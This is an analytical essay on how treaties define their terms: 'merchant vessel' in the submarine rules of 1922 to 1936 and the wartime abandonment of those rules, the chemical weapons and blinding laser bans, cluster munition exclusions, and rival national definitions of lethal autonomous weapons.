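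2. An officer went aboard to examine the ship's papers and, if necessary, its cargo. Lawyers call this visit and search.
3. If the ship was liable to capture, the captor normally put some of its own sailors on board and sent the ship to port, where a court decided whether the capture was lawful.
4. If that was impossible, the captor could sometimes sink the ship, but only after moving the passengers, crew and papers to a place of safety.

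Article 22 of the 1930 treaty applied these rules to submarines. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the passengers and crew would be safe in the existing weather, with land close by or another vessel able to take them on board. George Grafton Wilson, in *The Submarine and Place of Safety*, took this to mean that people had to be in no more danger after leaving their ship than on board. The article made exceptions for ships that persistently refused to stop after a proper summons or actively resisted visit or search.

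A submarine lacked the armour, heavy guns and spare crew that allowed a cruiser to follow this procedure. It had to surface, where many merchant ships could outrun it and a single shell through the hull could stop it from diving again. According to a naval memorandum in theleansubmariner's *Memorandum Number 68 Future Submarine Warfare 1923* (2017), a submarine therefore had to attack from under water any vessel whose guns matched or outranged its own. The merchant ship might also ram the submarine or report its position by radio while it waited on the surface.

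An American naval critic, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 1932, concluded that the procedure was futile for a lone submarine. Even if the ship stopped and the search showed that it was a lawful prize, the submarine had no room for the people on board and so could not legally sink it. A commander who obeyed the rules would take a serious risk only to learn what was in the hold. Merchant captains could work this out too, so if a submarine surfaced close by, they would reasonably assume that its commander meant to break the law, and would run.

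However, fleeing could amount to "persistent refusal to stop". The critic pointed out that under the older law a warship could use force to stop a fleeing merchant ship and then capture it, but could not sink it with everyone on board merely for fleeing. Article 22, though meant to protect passengers, appeared to allow such a sinking, even if the ship was a 50,000-ton liner.

A simpler way around the procedure was to claim that the target was not a "merchant vessel". Article 22 protected only merchant vessels, and the treaty did not define the term. A submarine could sink an enemy warship on sight. If a cargo ship stopped being a merchant vessel because it carried guns or helped the navy, its attacker did not have to surface, search it or find a place of safety for anyone aboard.

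### Root's refusal to define the term

The negotiators had been warned about this in Washington. After the British proposal to abolish submarines failed, the American delegate Elihu Root, a former Secretary of State, drafted a separate treaty on their use. Under it, the existing rules bound submarines, and a submarine unable to follow them had to let the ship go. Anyone who broke the rules could stand trial as if for piracy, even if a superior had ordered the attack. A further article banned the five powers from using submarines against commerce at all. The reason given in its text, which Salmond prints, was that submarines could not in practice attack commerce without endangering the lives of neutrals and civilians.

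Carlo Schanzer, the head of the Italian delegation, thought a clear definition of merchant craft would be useful. Root replied that in the history of international law "no term had been better understood", and that definitions "would only serve to weaken and confuse it" (Mallison and Mallison, *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*).

The delegates did not share one understanding of "merchant vessel". *Submarine War*, a January 1922 newspaper report in Papers Past, says that the French dropped their request for a definition while the Italians kept pressing for one. The British then insisted that they would arm their merchant ships in wartime whatever the new treaty said, and the conference left each nation to settle the question for itself when war came. Another report in Papers Past says that the French had a different concern, which was to prevent large, fast liners from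 becoming cruisers.

Root's government had known about the problem for years. In January 1916 it proposed a bargain, recorded in the U.S. State Department's *Part II*, under which merchant ships would stop carrying guns and submarines would follow the rules. It conceded, as Wilson notes, that arming merchant ships had put submarines under restrictions that "did not seem just or reasonable". The Allies refused the bargain. A definition in 1922 would have had to settle whether an armed merchant ship kept its protection, and Britain would not have signed a text that removed it. Root's answer makes more sense as a way to save the treaty than as a statement about the law.

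The main Washington treaty made matters worse by allowing governments to stiffen merchant ships' decks for 6-inch guns in peacetime, although it prohibited most other preparations for turning them into warships. From 1930, an ordinary submarine could carry no gun larger than 5.1 inches. A merchant ship could therefore be ready to carry a bigger gun than the one on the submarine that was supposed to surface and search it.

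Two American admirals expected the submarine treaty to fail. William Sims, whom Douglas quotes, thought it "really impossible to understand what it means" and saw no use in rules of war whose terms nobody had accurately defined. Better drafting could have met that objection, but not the admirals' others. Sims also believed that any nation facing defeat would use its submarines to save itself, whatever the public thought. William Pratt compared the treaty to Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol then in force, and said it was "made to be broken".

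The treaty never took effect. Four of the five signatories had ratified it by 1927, but it needed all five, and France held out.

### Article 22 and the Protocol of 1936

Article 22 of the 1930 treaty dropped the threat of trial for piracy and the complete ban on attacking commerce, but it still did not define "merchant vessel". A committee of jurists at the conference recorded an explanation that the term did not cover a merchant ship that was, at the moment, taking part in hostilities in a way that made it lose a merchant ship's immunity. The explanation did not specify which acts would have that effect.

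France and Italy did not ratify this treaty either, but Article 22 soon gained wider support. In June 1935 Germany told the British that it would follow the rules whether or not other powers did. The First Lord of the Admiralty, Sir Bolton Eyres Monsell, told Parliament that Germany had agreed never to return to unrestricted submarine warfare. Hansard (1935) records that Aneurin Bevan then asked whether a nation close to defeat would keep such a promise if breaking it could bring victory. Eyres Monsell answered that doubting this meant giving up on treaties altogether and returning to "jungle rule".

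On 6 November 1936 all five naval powers signed a protocol that repeated Article 22 word for word. Germany joined later that month, and Wilson counts 34 more states that followed within a year or two. According to lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936), the Protocol is still in force and has 53 parties. The countries that would fight the next naval war had all accepted the rule, including the term whose definition they had never agreed on.

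### Convoys, guns, radios and ramming

Four practices made it hard to say whether a ship was still a merchant vessel. Sailing in convoy was the easiest to classify, because lawyers usually held that a ship that accepted an escort of enemy warships was resisting search. The escort would open fire on any submarine that surfaced, so ordering the ship to stop would have been pointless.

The traditional view, which the 1932 critic accepted, was that a merchant ship could carry guns for defence without becoming a warship. Otto Kranzbühler, the German naval lawyer who defended Admiral Karl Dönitz at Nuremberg, argued that this made no sense once ships in convoy had lost their protection from attack without warning. Fenrick's *Comments on Sally V. and W. Thomas Mallison's Paper* reproduces his argument. In Kranzbühler's example, a large merchant ship capable of 20 knots sails in convoy with a trawler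 that has two guns and can make only 15. A submarine may sink the merchant ship without warning. If the owner moves the guns to the merchant ship and it sails alone, it can use its full speed and is harder to attack, yet it would regain its protection.

The comparison is persuasive about the danger to the submarine but goes too far, because an escort is there to fight, whereas the captain of an armed merchant ship may still decide to stop when ordered. A submarine commander also could not tell from the gun alone whether its crew would fire only in self-defence, since its use could change from defensive to offensive without any change to the ship. The British instructions of 1938, which Mallison and Mallison quote, told merchant captains that if the enemy began sinking ships without warning, they could fire on a submarine before it had attacked or demanded surrender.

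Radio reports raised a similar problem. The British Admiralty ordered merchant ships to report the position of any submarine they saw, and a report could bring aircraft within minutes. Kranzbühler pointed out that even a hospital ship loses its immunity if it transmits military information. But a threatened ship also radios for help, and the same message may both save its passengers and direct a destroyer to the submarine. If using the radio removes protection, a ship under attack still counts as a merchant vessel only if it doesn't report the attack.

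Ramming a submarine that has ordered a ship to stop is plainly active resistance. The difficulty arose when the Admiralty announced on 1 October 1939 that it had told British ships to ram submarines if they could. Under Article 22 and the jurists' statement, a ship's status depended on its own conduct, so a ship that had never tried to ram anything was still a merchant vessel. The German navy reasoned instead from the orders given to the whole merchant fleet, which meant that no British ship counted as a merchant vessel any longer.

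### From the rules to unrestricted warfare, 1939 to 1945

Germany included the Protocol in its 1939 instructions to submarine commanders. On 3 September, the day Britain entered the war, the submarine U-30 nevertheless sank the liner *Athenia* without warning. Its commander said he had taken the ship for an armed merchant cruiser, a liner converted into a warship. The British had decided in 1937 to organise convoys only if an enemy resumed unrestricted submarine warfare, and they now concluded that Germany had done so.

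Over the following weeks, the German navy removed protection from one group of ships after another, according to the Nuremberg judgment in the text published by PHDN, a French history website. Submarines first received orders to attack ships that sailed in convoy, refused to stop or used their radios on sighting a submarine. On 21 September the orders were extended to any ship, neutral or not, sailing at night without lights in the English Channel. On 17 October, after reports that British ships were carrying guns and attacking submarines on sight, Dönitz ordered attacks without warning on all enemy merchant ships.

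Germany then turned to neutral ships, warning them in November that it could not guarantee their safety around the British Isles and the French coast. In January 1940 it authorised submarines to sink ships without warning close to enemy coasts, in waters where "the use of mines can be pretended". It exempted ships from the United States, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union. The pretence suggests that the German command did not expect anyone to believe that these neutral ships had stopped being merchant vessels, since it would have had less need to blame mines if it had thought the attacks lawful.

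Within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the US Chief of Naval Operations ordered the Pacific Fleet to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare", without working through the categories of merchant vessel. Until then, American submarines had carried instructions that required them to follow the Protocol. Theodore Roscoe, in a semi-official history that Fenrick quotes, wrote that there "were to be no merchant ships in the Pacific" for the rest of the war. American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost. The Soviet Union was neutral in the Pacific war, and the submarines left alone its ships trading between Siberia and North America.

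### The judgment on Dönitz

Dönitz commanded Germany's submarines and, from 1943, its whole navy. The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg had to decide whether his orders violated the Protocol. It reached different conclusions about British ships, neutral ships and rescue.

The tribunal was "not prepared to hold Dönitz guilty" for attacking armed British merchant ships, because it found that Britain had armed its merchant ships, often sent them in convoys with armed escorts and made them part of its naval intelligence network by having them report submarines. It still did not define a merchant vessel. Fenrick thinks the judgment in effect cleared Dönitz over attacks on all enemy merchant ships, since the warring states had absorbed nearly all of them into their war efforts.

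The tribunal found that Germany had violated the Protocol by sinking neutral ships that entered large areas of sea it had declared operational zones. The states that negotiated the Protocol knew about such zones, because both sides had used them in the First World War, but they made no exception for them. Kranzbühler drew the opposite conclusion from this omission, arguing that governments wishing to abolish a well-known practice would have said so. The tribunal's reading fits the text better, because Article 22 lists its exceptions and entering a zone is not one of them.

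Mallison and Mallison object that the tribunal treated all neutral ships as independent traders. From the summer of 1940, Britain refused port facilities throughout the Commonwealth to any ship without a British warrant, which forced many neutral ships into British service. Some sailed in British convoys, where a submarine could not tell them apart from enemy ships. The objection is a good one for neutral ships in convoy, but it does much less to justify attacking a ship because of its location. The German orders of January 1940 also came before the warrant scheme.

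The prosecution accused Dönitz of ordering submarines to kill survivors, relying partly on an order of September 1942. The crew of a German submarine had sunk the British troopship *Laconia*, found about 1,800 Italian prisoners on board, and broadcast an appeal for help. Several submarines joined the rescue, but an American aircraft bombed one of them while it was towing lifeboats. Dönitz then gave the order, which forbade his crews to rescue survivors except those who had useful information. The tribunal called his orders ambiguous and deserving of "the strongest censure", but did not find that he had deliberately ordered the killing of survivors.

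The tribunal did find him guilty of violating the Protocol's provisions on rescue. The defence said that aircraft had made rescue too dangerous. In the part of the judgment published by PHDN, the tribunal replied that this might be true but made no difference, because a commander who could not bring the passengers and crew to safety was not allowed to sink a merchant vessel and had to let it pass.

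The breaches did not add to Dönitz's ten-year sentence. The tribunal took into account a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. It also had answers from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare from its first day in the war.

### Vague wording, reprisal and military need

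The missing definition did have some effect. The German orders of September and October 1939 dealt with convoys, radios and guns in turn, much as a lawyer might, and at Nuremberg the defence succeeded on the ships whose status was most debatable. A clear rule on whether armed ships kept their protection would have taken away one side's best argument. But Britain wanted to arm its ships and keep them protected, and its opponents had no reason to grant both. The negotiators could agree on the term "merchant vessel" because they left this dispute out of the text.

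Reprisal explains some of the timing. Britain introduced convoys after the *Athenia* was sunk, and Germany cited British guns and orders when it widened its attacks, so each government could describe its step as a response to the other's. The American order is harder to explain this way. Roscoe thought it owed more to military necessity than to reprisal, because sinking Japan's cargo ships would cripple its industry. The historian Talbott, whom Fenrick also cites, argues that the US Navy had decided on unrestricted warfare before Pearl Harbor.

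Military need was probably the main cause, since the clear parts of the rule failed along with the vague one. It was clear, for example, that a lifeboat in mid-Atlantic was not a place of safety. Germany's exemptions in January 1940 depended on a ship's nationality, not on whether it had guns or a radio. A precise definition might have delayed the rule's collapse by a few weeks or months, but it would not have made submarines safer on the surface. Fenrick adds that the Protocol was lopsided. Britain could stop enemy trade within the rules by using its surface fleet. Germany had too few surface ships to do this, so complying would have meant giving up its most effective weapon.

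The Protocol remains law, although navies now interpret it loosely. According to an article in the journal of the Naval Submarine League, the US Navy's handbook for commanders allows an attacker to consider the survival of its own forces, which the Protocol does not. Fenrick would keep the Protocol but treat ships as naval auxiliaries when a government at war controls their trade. Under that rule, many cargo ships would still have been protected in a limited conflict such as the Falklands war of 1982, but hardly any would have been in the Atlantic in 1940.

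## Definitions by purpose and by exclusion: chemical weapons, blinding lasers, cluster munitions

The naval powers left "merchant vessel" undefined because they could not agree on a definition, but states did agree on what they were banning in three later treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers define the banned weapons by their purpose. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions defines cluster munitions broadly, then exempts designs that meet a list of technical conditions.

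### Chemical weapons

Armies used chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide in the First World War, but these chemicals also go into many commercial products, according to *What Is A Chemical Weapon?*, a fact sheet from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, industry handles more than 55 million tonnes of chlorine a year. Banning all such substances would have closed factories, while banning only a list of specialised warfare agents would have left armies free to use chlorine.

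The negotiators' answer was the general purpose criterion. In the treaty text published by OPCW, every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and so does every precursor, meaning an ingredient used to make one. A chemical is toxic if its action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The treaty permits four kinds of purpose:

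- peaceful uses, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals
- military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

The type and quantity of a chemical must also fit the permitted purpose. A town waterworks may keep enough chlorine to treat its water, but water treatment would not explain a hundred times that amount, or any amount of the nerve agent sarin. Munitions and equipment specifically designed to release toxic chemicals also count as chemical weapons. Each component counts separately, so a government cannot escape the ban by storing shells apart from their contents.

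The convention also lists chemicals in three Schedules, which determine what governments must report and what inspectors check. Schedule 1 contains substances with almost no peaceful use, including sarin, and Schedule 3 contains those with large commercial markets. According to the annex reproduced by OPCW (2019), the Schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Chlorine is on none of them, partly because there is too much of it for any inspectorate to track, but it becomes a chemical weapon when someone intends to gas people with it.

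The criterion also covers substances that nobody has invented yet. A new poison is a toxic chemical as soon as a chemist makes it, and only routine reporting and inspection must wait until the parties amend the Schedules. The Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists developed in secret, were not on any Schedule in 2018, when attackers used one in England against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. The convention already prohibited that use, and the parties added the Novichoks to Schedule 1 the following year. The Trench notes that Russia tends to stress the Schedules over the general criterion, but that reading is hard to reconcile with the annex.

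### Tear gas and the police exception

The longest argument over the definition was about riot control agents such as CS, a tear gas. Under the compromise the OPCW describes, governments may keep these agents for law enforcement if they declare them, but may not use them as a method of warfare. A grenade that is lawful against rioters is therefore unlawful against soldiers in a trench. In November 2024 the OPCW reported that laboratories had found CS in a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian front-line trench. The United States still claims a right to use tear gas in some defensive situations in war, for example when an enemy uses civilians to screen an attack.

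The Chemical Weapons Convention does not define "law enforcement". In 2002 Russian security forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an anaesthetic gas, which killed more than 100 hostages. Russia could call the operation police work, although the chemical was far more dangerous than tear gas. In 2021 the parties decided, over Russia's opposition, that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. The convention allows this because its members can decide by a two-thirds vote when consensus fails. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so a single objection there would probably have left the question open.

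### Syria

Each party to the chemical weapons ban declares its weapons and the plants that made them. Inspectors from the OPCW verify their destruction and also visit civilian chemical factories. A party that suspects another of breaking the ban can demand an inspection of any site, but governments have been reluctant to use this power.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. President Bashar Assad's government said it had chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to an Associated Press report in Naharnet, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). In May, OPCW (2026) reported that inspectors had verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria declared. Yet an OPCW investigation found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks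 on the village of Latamenah in 2017. In 2021 the parties suspended Syria's right to vote or hold office in the OPCW, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors into sites they had not seen before. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The OPCW has reason to believe there were about 100 undeclared sites. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (2026) reports that the OPCW's executive council restored Syria's rights by consensus in July. By September the Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

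In Syria, sarin and chlorine presented inspectors with different problems. Sarin has no plausible civilian use in bulk, so inspectors who found a sarin bomb did not have to establish its purpose. Assad's government had to hide such weapons, and did so through what a council decision, OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), calls "more than 11 years of obstruction". It did not need to hide chlorine, because Syria could lawfully own cylinders of it, and the intention to use one as a weapon might become obvious only when a helicopter dropped it on a town. By then the dispute was about who had dropped it rather than what the chlorine was for. Russia blocked the renewal of a joint UN-OPCW investigation in 2017, and in 2018 the OPCW's members voted to let the organisation identify attackers itself.

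### Blinding lasers

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and these lasers can also injure eyes. Looking directly into even a low-power beam can destroy the part of the retina that sees fine detail, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The main American objection to banning every laser able to blind someone was that the ban would have covered the rangefinders on tanks. In January 1995 the US delegate Michael Matheson said the difficulties for legitimate uses of lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits", as quoted in Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*.

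Nine months later the United States accepted a ban that left those uses alone. The first review conference of the CCW adopted it as Protocol IV on 13 October 1995 (Doswald-Beck, 1996, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*). Article 1 of the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Blinding need only be "one of their combat functions", so adding another function does not exempt a weapon. The protocol protects only the naked eye and eyes with glasses or contact lenses, so it does not cover a soldier looking through binoculars. To count as permanent blindness, the loss of sight must be irreversible and leave the victim with vision worse than 20/200 in both eyes, which means being unable to read at 20 feet what a healthy eye reads at 200. The protocol therefore permits a "dazzler" that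 blinds a driver for a few seconds.

Article 3 excludes blinding that is an incidental or collateral effect of legitimate military use, including laser use against optical equipment. Suppose an army builds a laser to burn out the sights of enemy tanks. A gunner looking through one may go blind, but the weapon is lawful. If troops then turn it on infantry at close range, the blinding is deliberate, but the laser's designers built it for another purpose, so Article 1 might not apply. An accuser would then have to rely on Article 2, which requires all feasible precautions against permanent blindness.

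The protocol does not ban states from developing or possessing blinding lasers, and it provides no inspectors. Outsiders can sometimes infer a weapon's purpose from how its manufacturer advertises it. In 1995 a Chinese company advertised the ZM-87, a portable laser, as able to injure enemy soldiers' eyes. With more careful wording, a manufacturer could have sold much the same device as a countermeasure against gun sights.

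No army has openly used a blinding laser in war since the protocol came into force in 1998. This is weaker evidence of success than it seems, because few armies had such weapons to give up and all of them kept the lasers they relied on. The American objection narrowed the rule but also made possible a ban that the United States joined in 2009.

### What a purpose test gains and loses

Definitions based on a weapon's purpose last well because they do not mention a mechanism, so a government cannot evade them by redesigning a weapon for the same purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention covered the Novichok nerve agents without amendment. By contrast, the 1899 definition of expanding bullets relied on their construction, and within about a decade Britain had a new bullet that the definition did not cover.

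Violations of a purpose-based definition are hard to prove because nobody can observe an intention. The chemical weapons treaty partly compensates with quantities that inspectors can check. For example, a plant designed to make an unlisted chemical with weapons potential counts as a weapons facility if the country has no permitted use for more than a tonne of the chemical a year. Inspectors can compare output with demand without having to establish intent. This check works well for specialised agents but badly for chemicals such as chlorine, which any industrial country has an innocent explanation for making. The laser protocol has no equivalent check. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses autonomous weapons under the CCW, later rejected wording based on purpose for its own definition.

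### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, often hundreds of them, over a wide area. Those that fail to explode can kill people decades later. Nearly seven weeks of talks in the CCW in 2008 produced no agreement. Norway had already started separate negotiations, in which no government had a veto and several of the largest military powers took no part.

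These negotiations aimed to ban cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", according to a declaration quoted in Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs' *2008 Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008). The phrase did not specify which munitions those were. Some governments wanted to exempt models with a low failure rate. But failure rates on a test range are poor predictors of those in combat, where old fuses may land on soft ground or at a bad angle. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, clearance teams found that up to 10% of one type of self-destructing bomblet had failed, compared with about 1% in tests.

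The Dublin conference instead defined cluster munitions by features of their design. The treaty's definition, reprinted in the British statute schedule *Definitions of cluster munition, explosive bomblet etc* (2010), covers conventional munitions designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It excludes munitions that dispense flares or smoke, those made exclusively for air defence, and those that produce electrical or electronic effects. It also excludes weapons that meet all five conditions listed in the Canadian act published by Justice Canada. The table applies these conditions to a German artillery shell, the SMArt 155, and to a helicopter rocket that Britain had hoped to keep.

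| Condition | SMArt 155 | British CRV-7 rocket with M73 bomblets |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | Yes, two | Yes, nine |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | Yes | No, little more than 1 kg |
| Each can detect and engage a single target | Yes | No |
| Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism | Yes | No |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Yes | No |

The German shell releases two submunitions, which descend slowly while their sensors search the ground for a vehicle. A submunition that finds one fires a slug of metal at it. If it finds nothing, it is supposed to destroy itself, and if that fails, its battery runs down and it can no longer detonate. The shell is therefore not legally a cluster munition, although it is one in the everyday sense. The British rocket would have passed a test based only on the number of submunitions. Britain gave up the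 rocket during the Dublin conference.

These conditions are much easier to check than an intention, since an engineer can open a shell, count the submunitions and weigh them, but they are still proxies. The treaty bans the American CBU-105 bomb because it carries too many warheads (forty), even though they detect vehicles in much the same way as the German submunitions. Researchers found unexploded warheads from these bombs in Yemen in 2015, which suggests that the drafters were right not to rely on sensors and self-destruct devices alone.

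### Users outside the treaty, and Lithuania's withdrawal

The cluster munitions treaty has no inspectorate, and campaigners who publish an annual report do much of the checking. Parties must report on their stocks every year, but only about half do so regularly, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the campaigners' report. Even so, 42 parties have destroyed all the stocks they declared, a total of 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions.

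Mines Action Canada (2026) reports no confirmed use by any of the 112 parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions since they joined. Mali may become the first exception, but investigators have not established who used cluster munitions in the north of the country in May 2026. Mine Action Review argues that Mali would be responsible even if the Russian forces supporting its army had fired them, because a party is responsible for the actions of foreign forces it contracts.

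Most of the harm comes from states that never joined the treaty, so they do not need to argue that their weapons fall outside its definition. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used cluster munitions in 2025 or the first half of 2026. These weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine. A researcher told The National that campaigners had also received allegations of use by Israel and the United States but could not verify them (*Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions*, 2026). In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty. Russia was the only other state to vote against it.

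Lithuania had no cluster munitions when its parliament voted in July 2024 to leave the treaty. The withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025, after the required six months' notice. The government argued that Russia used these weapons and that Lithuania needed them to defend itself, but it did not dispute the definition. The treaty already allowed Lithuania to buy shells like the SMArt 155, so it needed to leave only if it wanted the option of using weapons that the definition covers. According to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), no state had previously left a humanitarian disarmament convention. Later in 2025, Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, also citing the threat from Russia.

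## "Autonomous": rival definitions in the weapons talks, 2013 to 2023

Autonomy is harder to check than the number of bomblets in a shell, because it depends on how much an operator leaves to the weapon, which can change from one mission to the next. The parties to the CCW agreed in 2013 to discuss "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, but ten years later they still hadn't agreed on a definition. Several governments had written their own, which differed so much that a gun that warships have carried since the 1980s was autonomous under some of them and not under others.

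### Functions, degrees and limits set in advance

Most weapons are autonomous in some functions but not in others. A drone may take off, hold its height and follow a route by itself while its pilot chooses every target. A sea mine cannot travel, but once laid and armed, it can sink a ship without anyone's approval. The ICRC therefore urged delegates to focus on how a weapon selects and attacks targets rather than how it moves or navigates.

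Autonomy in selecting targets is also a matter of degree. Specialists speak of a human "in the loop", who approves each attack, and a human "on the loop", who watches the weapon and can stop it. Some arrangements fall between the two, such as a system that proposes a target and fires unless the operator objects within ten seconds. The operator may also set limits before launch, such as the type of target, the area and how long the weapon may search. When an operator fires a homing torpedo at the only ship for 50 miles, its sensors play almost no part in selecting the target, but in a crowded strait the same torpedo might hit any of several ships.

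The *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), which the GGE adopted by consensus, gives similar reasons for doubting that technical criteria alone could set a general threshold of autonomy. It adds that the understanding of autonomy changes as technology advances. A torpedo that steered itself towards propeller noise was remarkable in 1943, but few people would call it autonomous today.

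Some governments try to distinguish "automated" from "autonomous" systems. An automated system follows fixed rules, so someone who knows the rules and the inputs can predict what it will do, whereas an autonomous system works out its own course of action. The ICRC (2016) reported that many of the experts it consulted saw no such clear line in the technology. Software that has learned to recognise tanks, for example, may follow fixed rules once its training ends, but no human can read them.

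### Four definitions

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), or Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator can override. The updated *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) drops the word "human" but, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, still defines an operator as a person.

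The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to attack individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The 2023 version explains that a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a particular model of tank is not. The classification depends on how far a person has narrowed down the targets. The sophistication of the weapon's computer does not affect it, a point the United States made to the other delegations in *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017).

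The directive requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it, but it does not ban anything. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in urgent cases. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The directive does not apply to mines.

The Red Cross definition is similar but has no such exclusions. In 2016 the ICRC defined an autonomous weapon system as any weapon with "autonomy in its critical functions", meaning it can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. The ICRC chose a broad definition so that delegates could draw on experience with weapons already in use. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, a statement to the CCW, calls it an "umbrella term"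 meant to help frame discussion.

Britain set a far more demanding test. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), an autonomous system must be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and able to choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. If ordered to keep enemy boats out of a bay, for example, such a system would work out for itself whether to warn a boat, block it or sink it. The ministry thought no such weapon existed or was likely to exist for many years, if ever, and said Britain did not intend to develop one.

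China submitted a list of features in April 2018. Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes all five:

- The weapon is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- It kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

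### The definitions applied to four weapons

The table applies these definitions to a sea mine that reacts to passing ships, a ship's close-in defence gun such as the Phalanx, a loitering munition and an attack drone. The Phalanx uses radar to find incoming missiles and, in its automatic mode, fires at them without an order. The loitering munition, like Israel's Harpy, circles over an area until it detects a type of radar stored in its memory, then dives into the radar. The drone's pilot chooses a target, but jamming then cuts the radio link and the drone finishes the attack by itself.

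| Weapon | US directive | ICRC | Britain, 2017 | China, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea mine | No, mines are excluded | Yes | No | No |
| Close-in defence gun in automatic mode | Yes, but exempt from senior review | Yes | No | No |
| Loitering munition hunting any radar of a given type | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Drone finishing an attack on a target its pilot chose | No, semi-autonomous | Debatable | No | No |

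Under the American directive, whether a loitering munition counts as autonomous depends partly on tactics. A munition that searches for any radar of a given type is autonomous, because a type of radar is a class of targets. But if officers have located a particular radar and time the launch so that a homing munition should detect nothing else, the directive treats the munition as semi-autonomous, even if it locks on to the target only after launch. An inspector could not tell by examining the munition which kind of attack its owner had planned.

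Whether the drone counts as autonomous depends on who chose the target. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to guide itself to a target that an operator has selected, so a drone that does this after losing its link is still semi-autonomous. If it looks for a new target, it is autonomous. The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft to be designed not to select new targets after losing contact. The 2023 version omits this requirement, but a drone intended to select new targets after losing contact would still need senior review because it would have an autonomous mode.

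Under the ICRC's definition, the drone attacks a target without human intervention but does not obviously select it, although the ICRC counts identifying and tracking as part of selection. If the target drives under trees and the drone has to find it again among similar vehicles, informed readers could disagree about whether the pilot's choice still decides what the drone hits.

None of the four weapons is autonomous by the British or Chinese definition. The British doctrine gives the Phalanx as an example of an automated weapon. An old contact mine comes closest to the Chinese definition, failing only the requirement that the weapon can learn. It is lethal, works without human intervention, often cannot be switched off from a distance and explodes against any hull that touches it.

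### Did governments define autonomy to protect their own weapons?

Tom Watts, an academic who gave evidence to a British parliamentary inquiry, argued in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that definitions of these terms reflect the perceived interests of those who write them. In a working paper, Russia (2018) made the connection openly, stating that existing military systems that are highly automated or autonomous should not count as LAWS. Many other governments also had existing systems to protect. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, cites an estimate that 89 countries use automatic air defences.

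China's position drew suspicion because of its timing. On 13 April 2018 its delegation called for a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) reports that, when asked, the delegation limited the ban to use, excluding development and production. Kania notes that on the same day the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. A weapon would fall outside China's definition if it had an off switch or could tell soldiers from civilians. The laws of war already forbid attacks that make no such distinction, so a ban on weapons with all five features would add little. The Chinese military's own dictionary defined an "artificial intelligence weapon" much more broadly, as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically.

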